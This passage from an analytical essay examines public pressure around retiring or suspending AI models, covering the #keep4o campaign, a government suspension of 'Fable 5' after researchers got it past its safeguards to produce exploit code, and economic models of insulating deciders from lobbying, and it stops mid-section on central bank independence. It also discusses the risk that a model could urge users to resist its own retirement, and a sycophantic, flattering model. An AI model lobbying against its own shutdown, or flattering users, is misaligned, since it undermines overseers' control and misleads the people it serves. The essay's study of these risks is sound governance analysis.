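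The outcry seems to have taught OpenAI that it had underestimated how much people depended on GPT-4o. Users who explained which part of their business had stopped working gave the company useful information, and OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model. But the pressure was also commercial. Free users could have depended on GPT-4o just as heavily, so restoring it only to subscribers makes more sense as a way to keep customers than as a response to harm. The reversal was also easy, because OpenAI still had the model and could switch it back on.

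None of this was relevant to whether GPT-4o was safe. In April 2025 OpenAI had rolled back an update that made the model too flattering and agreeable, and Wu notes that the company later listed lower "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Users were asking OpenAI to bring back a warmth that it regarded as partly a defect. When the trait that makes a model risky also makes it popular, users will protest most strongly in the cases where there is the best safety reason to withdraw the model.

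OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested more than before. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that activity peaked around the February retirement. More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep the model, but OpenAI retired it on schedule.

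The movement was also concentrated. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each, and people had viewed them 58 million times by the time Wu collected them. A few thousand committed people can therefore look like a much larger public, even without automation. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts by subject and by the reasons they gave, so the detailed percentages depend on how well it interpreted short and often cryptic messages.

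OpenAI gave more notice the second time. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese- and English-language reactions to the August withdrawal, recommends clear schedules and a period in which old and new models run side by side, to soften the backlash. Users had both models for six months, followed by two weeks' formal warning, and the backlash grew. Notice gives people time to adapt, but campaigners can also organise around the deadline. The main benefit to OpenAI may have been that users could no longer complain that the change was sudden, as Altman had conceded it was in August.

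Fewer people were using the model, too. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. On a base of 700 million, that would be 700,000 people, which is a large number but a small part of the business. The company had helped to bring the number down. Free users could no longer select GPT-4o, and in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A developer that wants to retire a popular model can first reduce its number of users by making it harder to reach. This may be a sensible way to move people off a product gradually, but it makes low use weak evidence that few people wanted the model.

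OpenAI also had better replacements to offer. It said it had used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had given users more control over how warm the newer models sounded. Many campaigners were unpersuaded. Among posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said nothing else was equivalent, and only 2% of all the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about switching to something else. But the replacements only had to satisfy enough other users to keep the protest small relative to ChatGPT's whole user base.

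By then OpenAI also faced pressure to retire GPT-4o despite users' objections, because families had sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. OpenAI's employees had helped to reverse the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave, but they do not appear to have taken up the users' cause. In November 2025 one member of the technical staff wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

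So many things changed between August and February that nobody can say which of them kept OpenAI from reversing its decision. The company's cancellation figures would be better evidence than a guess, because they would show how much money it risked losing each time.

The retirement was also incomplete. OpenAI removed the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its service for developers on 17 February, but Wu found that a fixed version from November 2024 was still available there in August 2026. Users with some technical skill could therefore keep using a closely related model, which may have drawn a few of the most capable organisers away from the campaign.

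An earlier retirement at Anthropic caused much less trouble. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would phase out three Claude 3 models, and it shut off access two months later. On 2 August, about 200 people held a mock funeral for one of them in a San Francisco warehouse, with eulogies and a ritual to resurrect it, according to Platformer. Anthropic did not bring the model back. Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so the longer notice can't fully explain the quieter response.

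### Fable 5's suspension and return

In the Fable 5 case, the government ordered a suspension. Anthropic released the model to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

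On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees. (Some online summaries give the date as 18 June, when four House members wrote to the department about the order.) Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was acting at President Trump's direction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back when he realised that the order meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

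Private pressure may have helped bring about the order. Axios reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is Anthropic's partner but also develops its own models. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, would not confirm or deny to Congress that Jassy had raised concerns. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said the department had not put the order through a review by other agencies because the law did not require one. Whatever the call's effect, the person deciding on a shutdown needs protection from people who want the system shut down as well as from people who want it kept.

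The most prominent objectors were cybersecurity professionals. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director on a website called Free Fable. It had 126 signatures when SC Media counted them, including at least 26 from current or former heads of corporate security and 21 from chief executives. It had nearly 150 by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories asked the government to lift the order. According to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*, they also asked it to make future rules with outside experts through a democratic process, give companies time to fix problems, and impose no more restriction than safety required.

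These people had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to form the kind of attachment that GPT-4o inspired. They argued that its absence would do harm. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, points out in *On Fable and Export Controls* that many independent programmers rely on AI to fix flaws before attackers can use them. Ordinary customers had practical complaints. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a late-June report on the model's expected return, developers found automated jobs frozen halfway through, and companies hurried to switch to rivals, including cheaper Chinese models.

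Unlike the TikTok callers to Congress, the letter's signatories based their central argument on a claim the government could test. They said that other available models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. If so, suspending Fable 5 protected nobody. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to the models and Amazon's report could repeat the test.

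Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down Mythos abilities they had earlier described as a threat. A decision-maker who knew this might reasonably have discounted some of the signatures while still checking the technical claim.

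The administration listened less carefully to at least one expert. Anthropic had brought in a well-known security researcher, who had previously advised the government, to assess Amazon's finding. Axios reported that the administration cast this person as a "radical Democrat". If officials treat expert evidence as partisan pressure, they lose the benefit of that evidence. Publicity makes this more likely because it forces people to take sides.

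On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order, whether other models had the same ability, what it would take to restore access, and who in the administration would decide. Six days after the government had suspended one of the world's most advanced AI models, legislators with a special interest in the subject did not know who had the power to restore it. The public cannot easily reach an official it cannot identify, but people with private access to the administration could still find the right person.

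The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it withdrew the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

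Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

There is decent evidence that the technical work mattered. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to sources for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). A US official told Axios that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the government's AI testing body) and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's initial changes inadequate and asked for more. If the government had only wanted a way out of an unpopular decision, it would have had little reason to reject the first fix.

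However, the fix was narrow compared with the order. The government had taken two models away from everyone, and it restored access after Anthropic blocked one technique that, by the company's account, revealed only capabilities that other models also had. Anthropic also says that the testing centre's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the model was not much more dangerous on 12 June than on 1 July, and something besides the classifier helped to change the government's mind. Possible influences include the open letter, the questions from Congress, customers' moves to Chinese models and complaints from allied countries.

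Or the two sides may have struck a bargain. The government got promises about future models that were unrelated to Amazon's finding. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to show investors that officials would not switch off its products at any moment, which Bove suggests gave it a strong reason to settle. In that case, both sides would have been under pressure, and the classifier would have given each a respectable reason to end the dispute. The published evidence can't separate the effects of the pressure from those of the technical changes, because both occurred in the same eighteen days and the people who know most about the talks had a stake in how the talks looked.

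Five senators complained about this secrecy in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August, a month after the model's return. They noted that the department and Anthropic had negotiated the outcome out of public view, and asked for the criteria the government uses to impose, narrow or lift such restrictions. If the government had published its criteria in advance, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5's test results met them, which would have made it easier to distinguish a decision based entirely on the evidence from a concession.

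### Whether the products took part

TikTok's campaign began with a message that the company wrote and the app delivered. There is no similar evidence for the two AI models. The company statements, press reports and official letters on Fable 5 do not describe the model taking part in the effort to bring it back. It was offline from 12 June, so it could hardly have taken part after that. Before then, it had no obvious basis for predicting an order that surprised its developer.

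GPT-4o is harder to judge. It was also offline during the most intense part of the August 2025 protest, but in early 2026 it remained available to subscribers for the two weeks between the announcement and its retirement. Upset users could discuss the retirement with the model itself, which may well have agreed with them and helped them write their posts. Wu and Lai studied what people published, not their conversations with GPT-4o, so neither study can show how often this happened. OpenAI has the conversation logs needed to find out.

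*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make users' attachment a safety concern. The #keep4o movement is consistent with that warning, but equally consistent with other explanations, since people also protest when companies withdraw products that can't converse.

Wu notes that during the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, OpenAI asked GPT-4o, the model it was withdrawing, to write its own eulogy. The request was presumably a joke, but it invited an audience that already thought of GPT-4o as a friend to see a software update as a death.

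A sudden suspension gives the system no chance to talk to users about the decision, but users can legitimately complain that they had no warning. Advance notice is fairer to them, but it keeps the system in conversation with them while the decision can still change, so the system could urge them to oppose it. A developer could keep the notice period and reduce this risk by telling users about the retirement directly, training the model to answer questions about it briefly and neutrally, and letting outside researchers check a sample of conversations for such appeals.

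## When a decider who ignores public opinion decides better

Economists and political scientists have modelled when an official who answers to the public decides worse than one who doesn't. In these models, an official who ignores public opinion generally decides better when the public knows little about the issue and won't soon learn whether the decision was right. Both conditions could easily hold when a decider considers suspending or withdrawing an AI system on safety grounds. But the same research gives reasons to leave important decisions to accountable officials. Most of it also takes public opinion as given, whereas an AI system can change what people think about its own shutdown.

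### Why officials pander

In 1950 Earl Warren, the governor of California, proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar oath for university teachers, and his later writings show that he knew the law was likely to be ineffective. But he faced a difficult re-election, and polls showed that frightened voters wanted anti-communist laws. Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, uses the case to illustrate pandering, which the political scientist Kenneth Shotts defines as carrying out a policy that voters think is best for them when the official knows another would be better.

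Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), asked when the public should accept this risk. In their model, someone chooses between two actions in each of two periods. The public thinks the popular action is right with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Officials know which action is right, but an official shares the public's interests only with probability *c*, which is also more than one half. Officials want to leave a legacy by making the choice they prefer, and they want to stay in office. The table shows how many of the two decisions the public can expect to be right if it learns nothing about the results of the first before the election.

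| Who decides | Expected right decisions | If *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 2*p* | 1.20 |
| An official whom voters cannot remove | 2*c* | 1.40 |
| An elected official who cares more about office than legacy | *p* + *c* | 1.30 |
| An elected official who cares more about legacy than office | *c*[1 + *c* + 2*p*(1 − *c*)] | 1.44 |

An elected official who cares more about staying in office than about legacy always takes the popular action in the first period, so voters learn nothing about the official's interests. The first-period decision follows the public's own guess, and the second is an official's free choice. The result is the average of the first two rows, so it can't beat the better of them. An official who cares more about legacy acts on their own judgment, and voters dismiss anyone who takes the unpopular action. Elections do some good in this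 case because the dismissed officials, though some were right, are less likely as a group to share the public's interests.

When it is expensive to find out which action is right, elected officials have less reason than unaccountable ones to investigate, because pandering requires only a poll. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials are better suited to technical decisions. Testing whether an AI system can help someone attack a power grid is technical and expensive, and users can't find out through everyday tasks such as writing emails.

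Elections work much better when voters soon find out whether the decision was right. Suppose an official values another term twice as much as making their preferred choice now. Always taking the popular action can be the official's best strategy only if the chance that voters find out before the election is below 25%. If the chance is above 50%, even an official who doesn't share the public's interests takes the right action in the first period, because voters will probably discover and punish a wrong one. With the numbers in the table, the public can then expect 1.7 right decisions, compared with 1.4 from an official it can't remove.

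Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Shotts published a related model in 2001, in *Leadership and Pandering*. In their model, voters are unsure how competent an executive is, and competent executives have better information about which policy will work. Voters judge competence from the policy and from anything they learn about its results. An executive who thinks the popular policy is wrong may pander, depending on how strong the challenger is and how likely voters are to see the results before the election. But choosing an unpopular policy can sometimes improve the executive's chances of re-election, in some cases even when that policy is wrong. So a minister might shut down a popular AI system needlessly to look strong.

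There is some evidence that real officials behave this way. Canes-Wrone and Shotts examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise, they found that presidents followed public opinion more closely as re-election approached, and that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. A president who is almost sure to win or lose has little to gain from pandering, which would explain the pattern. Budgets are very different from AI safety, though, and voters can see more of their effects.

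The evidence on judges is mixed. Maskin and Tirole cite a study of US states that found more employment-discrimination charges where judges face re-election, which the study attributes to the judges' incentives. But they also cite research suggesting that elected judges are more independent than appointed ones. Appointed judges can have reason to please whoever appoints or promotes them, so removing elections may only change whom judges pander to.

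### Why voters may never learn that a shutdown was right

In the original model, voters are equally likely to learn the truth whichever action the official takes, but this isn't so for shutdown decisions. If a decider leaves a dangerous system running and it causes a disaster, people will probably find out. If the decider shuts it down in time, nothing happens, and the system's supporters can say nothing would have happened anyway. For example, nobody can list the attacks, if any, that Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 prevented.

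Shotts and Scott Ashworth describe a related problem that they call an asymmetric burden of proof. In their model, voters re-elect an official who does the popular thing unless someone proves it wrong, but re-elect one who does the unpopular thing only if someone proves it right. When proof is unlikely, the popular choice is safer for the official. An official who shuts down a popular AI system needs proof that the shutdown was right, but the shutdown itself makes that proof hard to get.

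We can calculate the difference by changing one assumption in Maskin and Tirole's model, so that voters learn the truth only when a dangerous system stays on and does harm. For the same official, who values another term twice as much as the right decision, pandering can now persist until the chance of exposure reaches 50%, instead of 25%. The threshold rises because an official who rightly shuts the system down can no longer be proved right before the election, while one who wrongly keeps it running still risks exposure.

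Ashworth and Shotts found that informative news media usually reduce pandering, but can increase it when journalists make honest mistakes, because an official may fear being wrongly condemned for an unpopular but correct decision. Media that criticise the official only when the evidence is overwhelming can sometimes lead to better decisions, because they remove that fear.

Better evidence after a decision could reduce the need to insulate deciders from public opinion. Maskin and Tirole suggest that independent evaluators with no power over the decision, such as the US government's audit office, can make elections work better by telling voters how officials performed. If a developer keeps the weights of a suspended AI model, evaluators could keep testing it and publish the results. The tests might show that the model could do what the decider feared, but not that anyone would have used it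 that way.

Maskin and Tirole also conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions. The larger an official's potential legacy, the less tempted the official is to give it up for another term, and elections still let voters remove officials whose interests differ from their own. This is a serious argument against insulating the decision to shut down a very dangerous AI system. It is weaker if a legacy depends on public recognition, because people rarely remember an official for preventing a disaster, and stronger if officials care mainly about knowing that they did the right thing.

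### Officials who want to impress experts

An insulated decider needs some motive to do the job well. Maskin and Tirole assume that unaccountable officials want to leave a legacy. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), assume instead that senior bureaucrats want to seem competent to their professional peers and possible future employers, while politicians want to perform just well enough to win re-election. In their model, both groups' results depend on ability, effort and luck, and observers see only the results.

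When ability varies more from one official to another, good results reveal more about a bureaucrat's ability, so the bureaucrat works harder to produce them. A politician works less, because the chance of meeting the required standard depends more on ability and less on effort. Suppose ability and luck each have a variance of 1. On the model's scale, the incentive to work is 0.50 for the bureaucrat and 0.28 for the politician. If the variance of ability rises to 4, the incentives become 0.80 and 0.18. Which official has the stronger incentive also depends on how much each values success, but greater variance in ability raises the bureaucrat's incentive and lowers the politician's in either case.

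This supports giving difficult technical judgments to career experts, but not the common view that bureaucrats are better whenever results are hard to measure. When luck plays a larger part in results, both kinds of official make less effort. An agency that decides on one dangerous AI system every few years, and rarely learns whether it was right, would give its experts little reason to work hard for their reputation alone.

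It also matters whom the experts want to impress. Alesina and Tabellini's example is a central banker, whose peers can compare inflation with a clear target. Many people qualified to judge frontier AI models could expect their next job to be at a company that builds them. Their career concerns might then make them lenient, or careful to avoid technical mistakes that a future employer would notice, and insulation from voters does not prevent this form of capture.

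In a companion paper on officials with several tasks, Alesina and Tabellini also argue that bureaucrats do better when vested interests have large stakes in the decision, or when officials would be tempted to break a promise after others had relied on it. The second condition is the classic argument for independent central banks. Politicians do better when the decision calls for flexibility or for compensating the losers. Shutting down a widely used system could meet all of these conditions. The developer has a great deal to lose, but so does a clinic that needs the system for its appointments, and a technical panel usually has no budget to help the clinic.

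### The cost of lobbying

Pressure can do harm even if it never changes a decision. *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) uses the term "influence costs" for the losses caused when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit. People spend time lobbying, the lobbying may lead the decider to make worse decisions, and the organisation may limit lobbying by adopting rules that would be inefficient if no one lobbied.

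Milgrom and Roberts explain why people won't believe a decider who promises to ignore lobbying. Some of what lobbyists say may be useful, and once the decider has heard it, they will want to use it. Employees expect this, so they lobby anyway. The decider also often needs their information. The US Congress has to ask the military how much money the military needs, and can't fully separate concern for national security from personal ambition and rivalry between the services in the answer. A board deciding whether to retire an AI model depends on the staff who built it in much the same way.

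One solution is to take away the decider's choice. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, assumes that changing jobs is costly for employees and that their contracts don't compensate them for later decisions that hurt them. Employees therefore waste working time trying to influence managers who have discretion. He concludes that an organisation should limit discretion most where a decision matters a lot to the people affected but little to the organisation.

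This fits the routine retirement of an old AI model better than an emergency shutdown. Users attached to the old model may care intensely about the date, while the developer, which has a newer model ready, may not. A fixed schedule could prevent much of the argument and do little harm. But the decision to suspend a model that might help someone make a weapon matters enormously to everyone, and a rigid rule could easily lead to the wrong choice. Milgrom was writing about employees who can't easily leave, but users of a model with secret weights are in a similar position.

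Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, shows that lobbying continues even when it misleads nobody. In his model, a manager who wants a particular decision can distort the evidence the decider sees. The decider expects this and corrects for it exactly. The manager keeps distorting the evidence because the decider would otherwise still make the correction and underestimate the manager's case. The amount of distortion rises with how much the manager cares, how far the two disagree, and how much weight the decider puts on the evidence.

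This waste grows when persuasion becomes easier. Powell assumes that the effort needed to distort the evidence rises with the square of the distortion. If technology halved the effort needed for any given distortion, managers would distort the evidence twice as much and put in twice as much effort overall. A decider could discourage lobbying by giving public opinion less weight, but would lose whatever the public knew.

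To correct exactly for lobbying, the decider must also know who is lobbying and what they want. Milgrom and Roberts warn that deciders cannot undo distortions when people's motives are unclear or the information is too complex. A decider who can't tell who is behind ten thousand letters may correct for the wrong source and do worse than one who takes the letters at face value.

### An illustrative calculation

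The following example compares an insulated decider with an accountable one, and shows how capture and a public campaign change the result. It does not come from any of these papers, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous. Failing to shut down a dangerous system causes a loss of 100, and shutting down a safe one causes a loss of 5. An insulated decider who has not been captured is right 85% of the time, whether the system is dangerous or safe. A captured decider never shuts the system down. An accountable decider follows majority opinion, which is right 75% of the time in both cases.

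| Decider | Cost of missed shutdowns | Cost of needless shutdowns | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated, not captured | 0.1 × 0.15 × 100 = 1.5 | 0.9 × 0.15 × 5 = 0.675 | 2.175 |
| Insulated, captured | 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Accountable, no campaign | 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.5 | 0.9 × 0.25 × 5 = 1.125 | 3.625 |
| Accountable, after a campaign | 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 | 0.9 × 0 × 5 = 0 | 5 |

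If the chance of capture is 20%, the expected loss under insulation is 0.8 × 2.175 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.74. The accountable decider is less accurate than an uncaptured expert but has a slightly lower expected loss, 3.63, because capture leads to the most harmful mistake.

Suppose a campaign lowers the chance that the majority supports a shutdown by 25 percentage points, whether or not the system is dangerous. If the system is dangerous, that chance falls from 75% to 50%. If it is safe, it falls from 25% to zero. The accountable decider's expected loss rises to 5.0, so insulation becomes the better choice. But if the chance of capture is 40%, the expected loss under insulation is 0.6 × 2.175 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.31, and accountability is again the better choice.

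In this example, insulation is better if the chance of capture is below about 18.5% without a campaign, or below about 36% with one. So the campaign roughly doubles the risk of capture that is worth accepting. Someone designing a protected body needs to estimate the risks of both capture and a campaign. People who want the AI system kept running may also try to persuade the public where the decider is accountable to it, and court the experts where the decider is insulated.

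The result depends heavily on the losses assigned to each mistake. If a needless shutdown counted as a loss of 20 instead of 5, the accountable decider's expected loss without a campaign would be 7.0. The campaign would lower it to 5.0 by preventing every needless shutdown. A campaign to keep a system running therefore does harm mainly when missing a real danger is much worse than switching off a safe system.

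A fixed rule can also do better than both deciders. With the original losses, shutting down every system that carries this level of risk would give a loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. That is less than both the accountable decider's loss after the campaign and the insulated decider's loss when the chance of capture is 40%. The rule does well because shutdown is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5 in 105, or about 4.8%. In practice nobody knows the chance of danger so precisely, and a company that lost every system with a 5% risk would dispute each estimate.

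### When the system can change public opinion

In the pandering models, the public's beliefs are fixed before the official decides. Maskin and Tirole also assume that the official reads the polls and that the public's view is more likely right than wrong. But if the party being judged can change the polls, a pandering official gives that party much of the control over the decision. An official who sincerely wants to please voters may then still serve the AI system or its developer.

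Other researchers have modelled attempts to shape public beliefs, though not by an AI system facing shutdown. *Polarization by Design* (2025) considers elites who can pay to change the public's preferences before a policy contest. As AI lowers the cost of persuasion, elites can increasingly choose those preferences instead of taking them as fixed. In the model, cheaper persuasion leads to faster polarisation. An evenly divided public is useful to an elite that may want a different policy later, because changing a few people's minds is then enough to change the majority.

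The same logic could apply to support for an AI system. A developer would need only enough public support that a modest campaign could prevent a majority for shutdown, and it could build that support years before any decision. The persuasion experiments with AI suggest that the effects of a single conversation mostly wear off within months, so early support would have to come from something more lasting, such as habit or dependence.

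*Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) studies a sender who designs public information to get a proposal accepted by voters who tend to believe what they want to be true. The sender does best by targeting the median voter, whose vote decides the outcome. The information that wins the vote also divides the voters most, because supporters become too optimistic and opponents too pessimistic. People who enjoy an AI system want it to be safe, so they may give too much weight to a reassuring safety report. A decider who saw only a poll would not know how much of the support came from wishful thinking.

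Insulation does not automatically lead to better decisions, because the AI system or its developer may supply most of the evidence that an insulated decider sees. Maskin and Tirole assume that officials know which action is right, but experts who learn about the system mainly from tests that its developer designed may be wrong even if they are sincere and face no threats. A campaign aimed at ten experts could also be much cheaper than one aimed at ten million voters, although experts have more time and skill to check what they hear.

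### What public opinion can add

Politicians who want to win do not always follow public opinion too closely. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (2024) models two candidates with private information who compete for a voter by proposing policies. In one version of the model, the candidates give too much weight to their private information, because a bold proposal makes a candidate look well informed. The voter would benefit if they moved some way back towards what the public already believed.

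Public opinion also helps in the numerical example. An uncaptured expert decider could shut the system down if either the expert assessment or majority opinion indicates danger. If errors in the two are independent, this rule lowers the expected loss without a campaign from 2.175 to 2.01. The gain is small because the decider shuts down more safe systems as well as more dangerous ones.

After the campaign, the same decider's expected loss is only 1.43, because the campaign has made public support for shutdown more informative. In the example, the majority now supports a shutdown only when the system is dangerous, so a decider who sees that support can trust it completely. Real campaigns would not have such clear effects, but a decider who knows that someone is campaigning to keep a system running should still learn more from support for shutdown than from opposition to it. An insulated decider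 can also use specific, checkable reports from users without following the majority.

Deciders who meet in private may still use evidence dishonestly. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models politicians with different constituencies who deliberate in private. Under some conditions, each politician has a reason to misreport their evidence to persuade colleagues to adopt the popular policy. Members of a company board could do the same if they depended on shareholders or staff who wanted an AI system kept running, and secrecy would hide the misreporting from outsiders.

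### Which shutdown decisions to insulate

The case for insulating deciders from public opinion is strongest when they are considering a temporary suspension based on technical evidence of serious danger. The public can't easily judge the evidence, delay may be harmful, and a mistaken suspension is easy to reverse. Maskin and Tirole argue that unaccountable officials should have narrower discretion than elected ones, because voters can't use unaccountable officials' choices to decide whom to keep. A protected panel might therefore be allowed to suspend a system for a limited time, but not to set general policy on AI.

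Permanently retiring a widely used system is different because millions of people may know what they would lose, and somebody has to decide how much help they should get. An elected official or an accountable board is better placed to make that choice, perhaps after protected experts have published their assessment of the danger. If the developer keeps the weights, there is usually time for this process because the system can stay suspended during the debate.

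Maskin and Tirole found that unaccountable officials make better decisions when a popular decision is likely to impose large losses on a minority. If most people enjoy a system that exposes a small group to serious harm, this favours insulating the shutdown decision from the majority. But if a minority depends on the system, as some disabled people might, protecting them from the majority could be a reason to keep it running.

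Insulation can also make it harder to know whom to blame. Fox and Jordan's *Delegation and accountability* shows that handing a decision to an expert can give a politician plausible deniability. In *The Unelected Hand?* (2024), voters see the policy that takes effect but not the politician's original proposal, which bureaucrats may have changed. A minister could publicly defend a popular AI system while relying on a panel to switch it off, or appoint a weak panel and blame the panel when the system stays on. To assign blame, voters would need to know who chose the panel, what its instructions were and whether the minister had tried to change its decision.

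## How central banks are protected, and how well it works

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate that affects the cost of mortgages and business loans. Elected leaders often want that rate lower than the bank does, especially before an election. Most countries now leave the decision to officials whom a president or prime minister can't easily dismiss, and economists have studied this protection for decades. Countries with well-protected central banks have tended to have lower inflation, but economists disagree about how much of the difference the protection caused. Since August 2025, President Trump has been trying to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He is the first president to try to fire a governor.

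### The problem independence was meant to solve

Governments that control money are tempted to create too much of it. The Continental Congress printed so much to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how Congress then limited its own power by chartering a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted the same for the next national bank, so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

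Even without printing banknotes, a modern government can be tempted to push for lower interest rates, because they raise spending and employment fairly quickly, while much of the inflation comes later. *The Political Business Cycle* (Nordhaus, 1975) showed how a government facing voters with short memories could stimulate the economy before an election and leave the inflation until afterwards.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem remains even if the government cares only about the public's welfare and nobody is fooled. In one of their examples, the government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, and says it won't build dams to protect any houses there. But people know the government will want to protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build. Economists call this time inconsistency, where each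 decision is sensible when someone makes it, but the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind.

Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) developed the argument for inflation in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*. In a standard version of the model, the government dislikes inflation, π. It also wants the economy's output, y, to be higher by an amount *k* than the level the economy can sustain, yₙ. Its loss is

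½π² + ½λ(y − yₙ − k)²

where λ is the weight it puts on output. Output rises above the sustainable level only if inflation turns out higher than the rate people expected, πᵉ, when they agreed wages and prices:

y = yₙ + b(π − πᵉ)

Here *b* is how strongly output responds to the surprise. Putting the second equation into the first gives

½π² + ½λ[b(π − πᵉ) − k]²

The government chooses inflation after people have formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. Its loss is smallest where the derivative with respect to π is zero:

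π + λb[b(π − πᵉ) − k] = 0

But people understand the government's aims and can do the same calculation, so they expect the inflation they get. Setting πᵉ equal to π leaves

π = λbk

This is the inflation bias. If λ is 0.5, *b* is 1 and *k* is 4, inflation is 2 percentage points higher than it needs to be, and output is no higher. The next table uses the same numbers to show why a simple promise of zero inflation doesn't solve the problem.

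| What happens | Inflation | Output above the sustainable level | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| People expect the government to break it, and it does | 2.00 | 0 | 6.00 |

Once people believe the promise, the government does better by breaking it. People foresee this, so everyone ends up in the last row.

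In a companion paper, Barro and Gordon asked whether a government's concern for its reputation could keep it honest. If people punish a broken promise by expecting high inflation for one year, the government in the example gains 1.33 this year by cheating and loses 2 next year. It will keep its word if it counts next year's loss at least two-thirds as heavily as this year's gain. A government that expects to lose office in three months may give next year's loss less weight than that and break its promise.

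Kenneth Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed giving the decision to somebody who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker who put a weight of 0.2 on output, rather than 0.5, would cut the bias from 2 points to 0.8. But this banker would also do less to protect output in a crisis. If an oil shock would take 3 points off output, the government would accept an extra point of inflation to limit the fall to 2 points, while the banker would let output fall by 2.5. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker cares more about inflation than the public does, but also cares about output.

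Some economists doubt that this model describes real central banks. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, wrote in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that he had seen no attempt at the Fed to push output above its sustainable level. If *k* is zero, so is the bias, and a government could get this result just by telling the bank not to aim above that level. Bennett McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to break a promise about inflation will also be tempted to break its promise to leave the banker alone. Delegation therefore helps only if an override is slower, more visible or harder than an ordinary change of policy.

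### The Fed's protections

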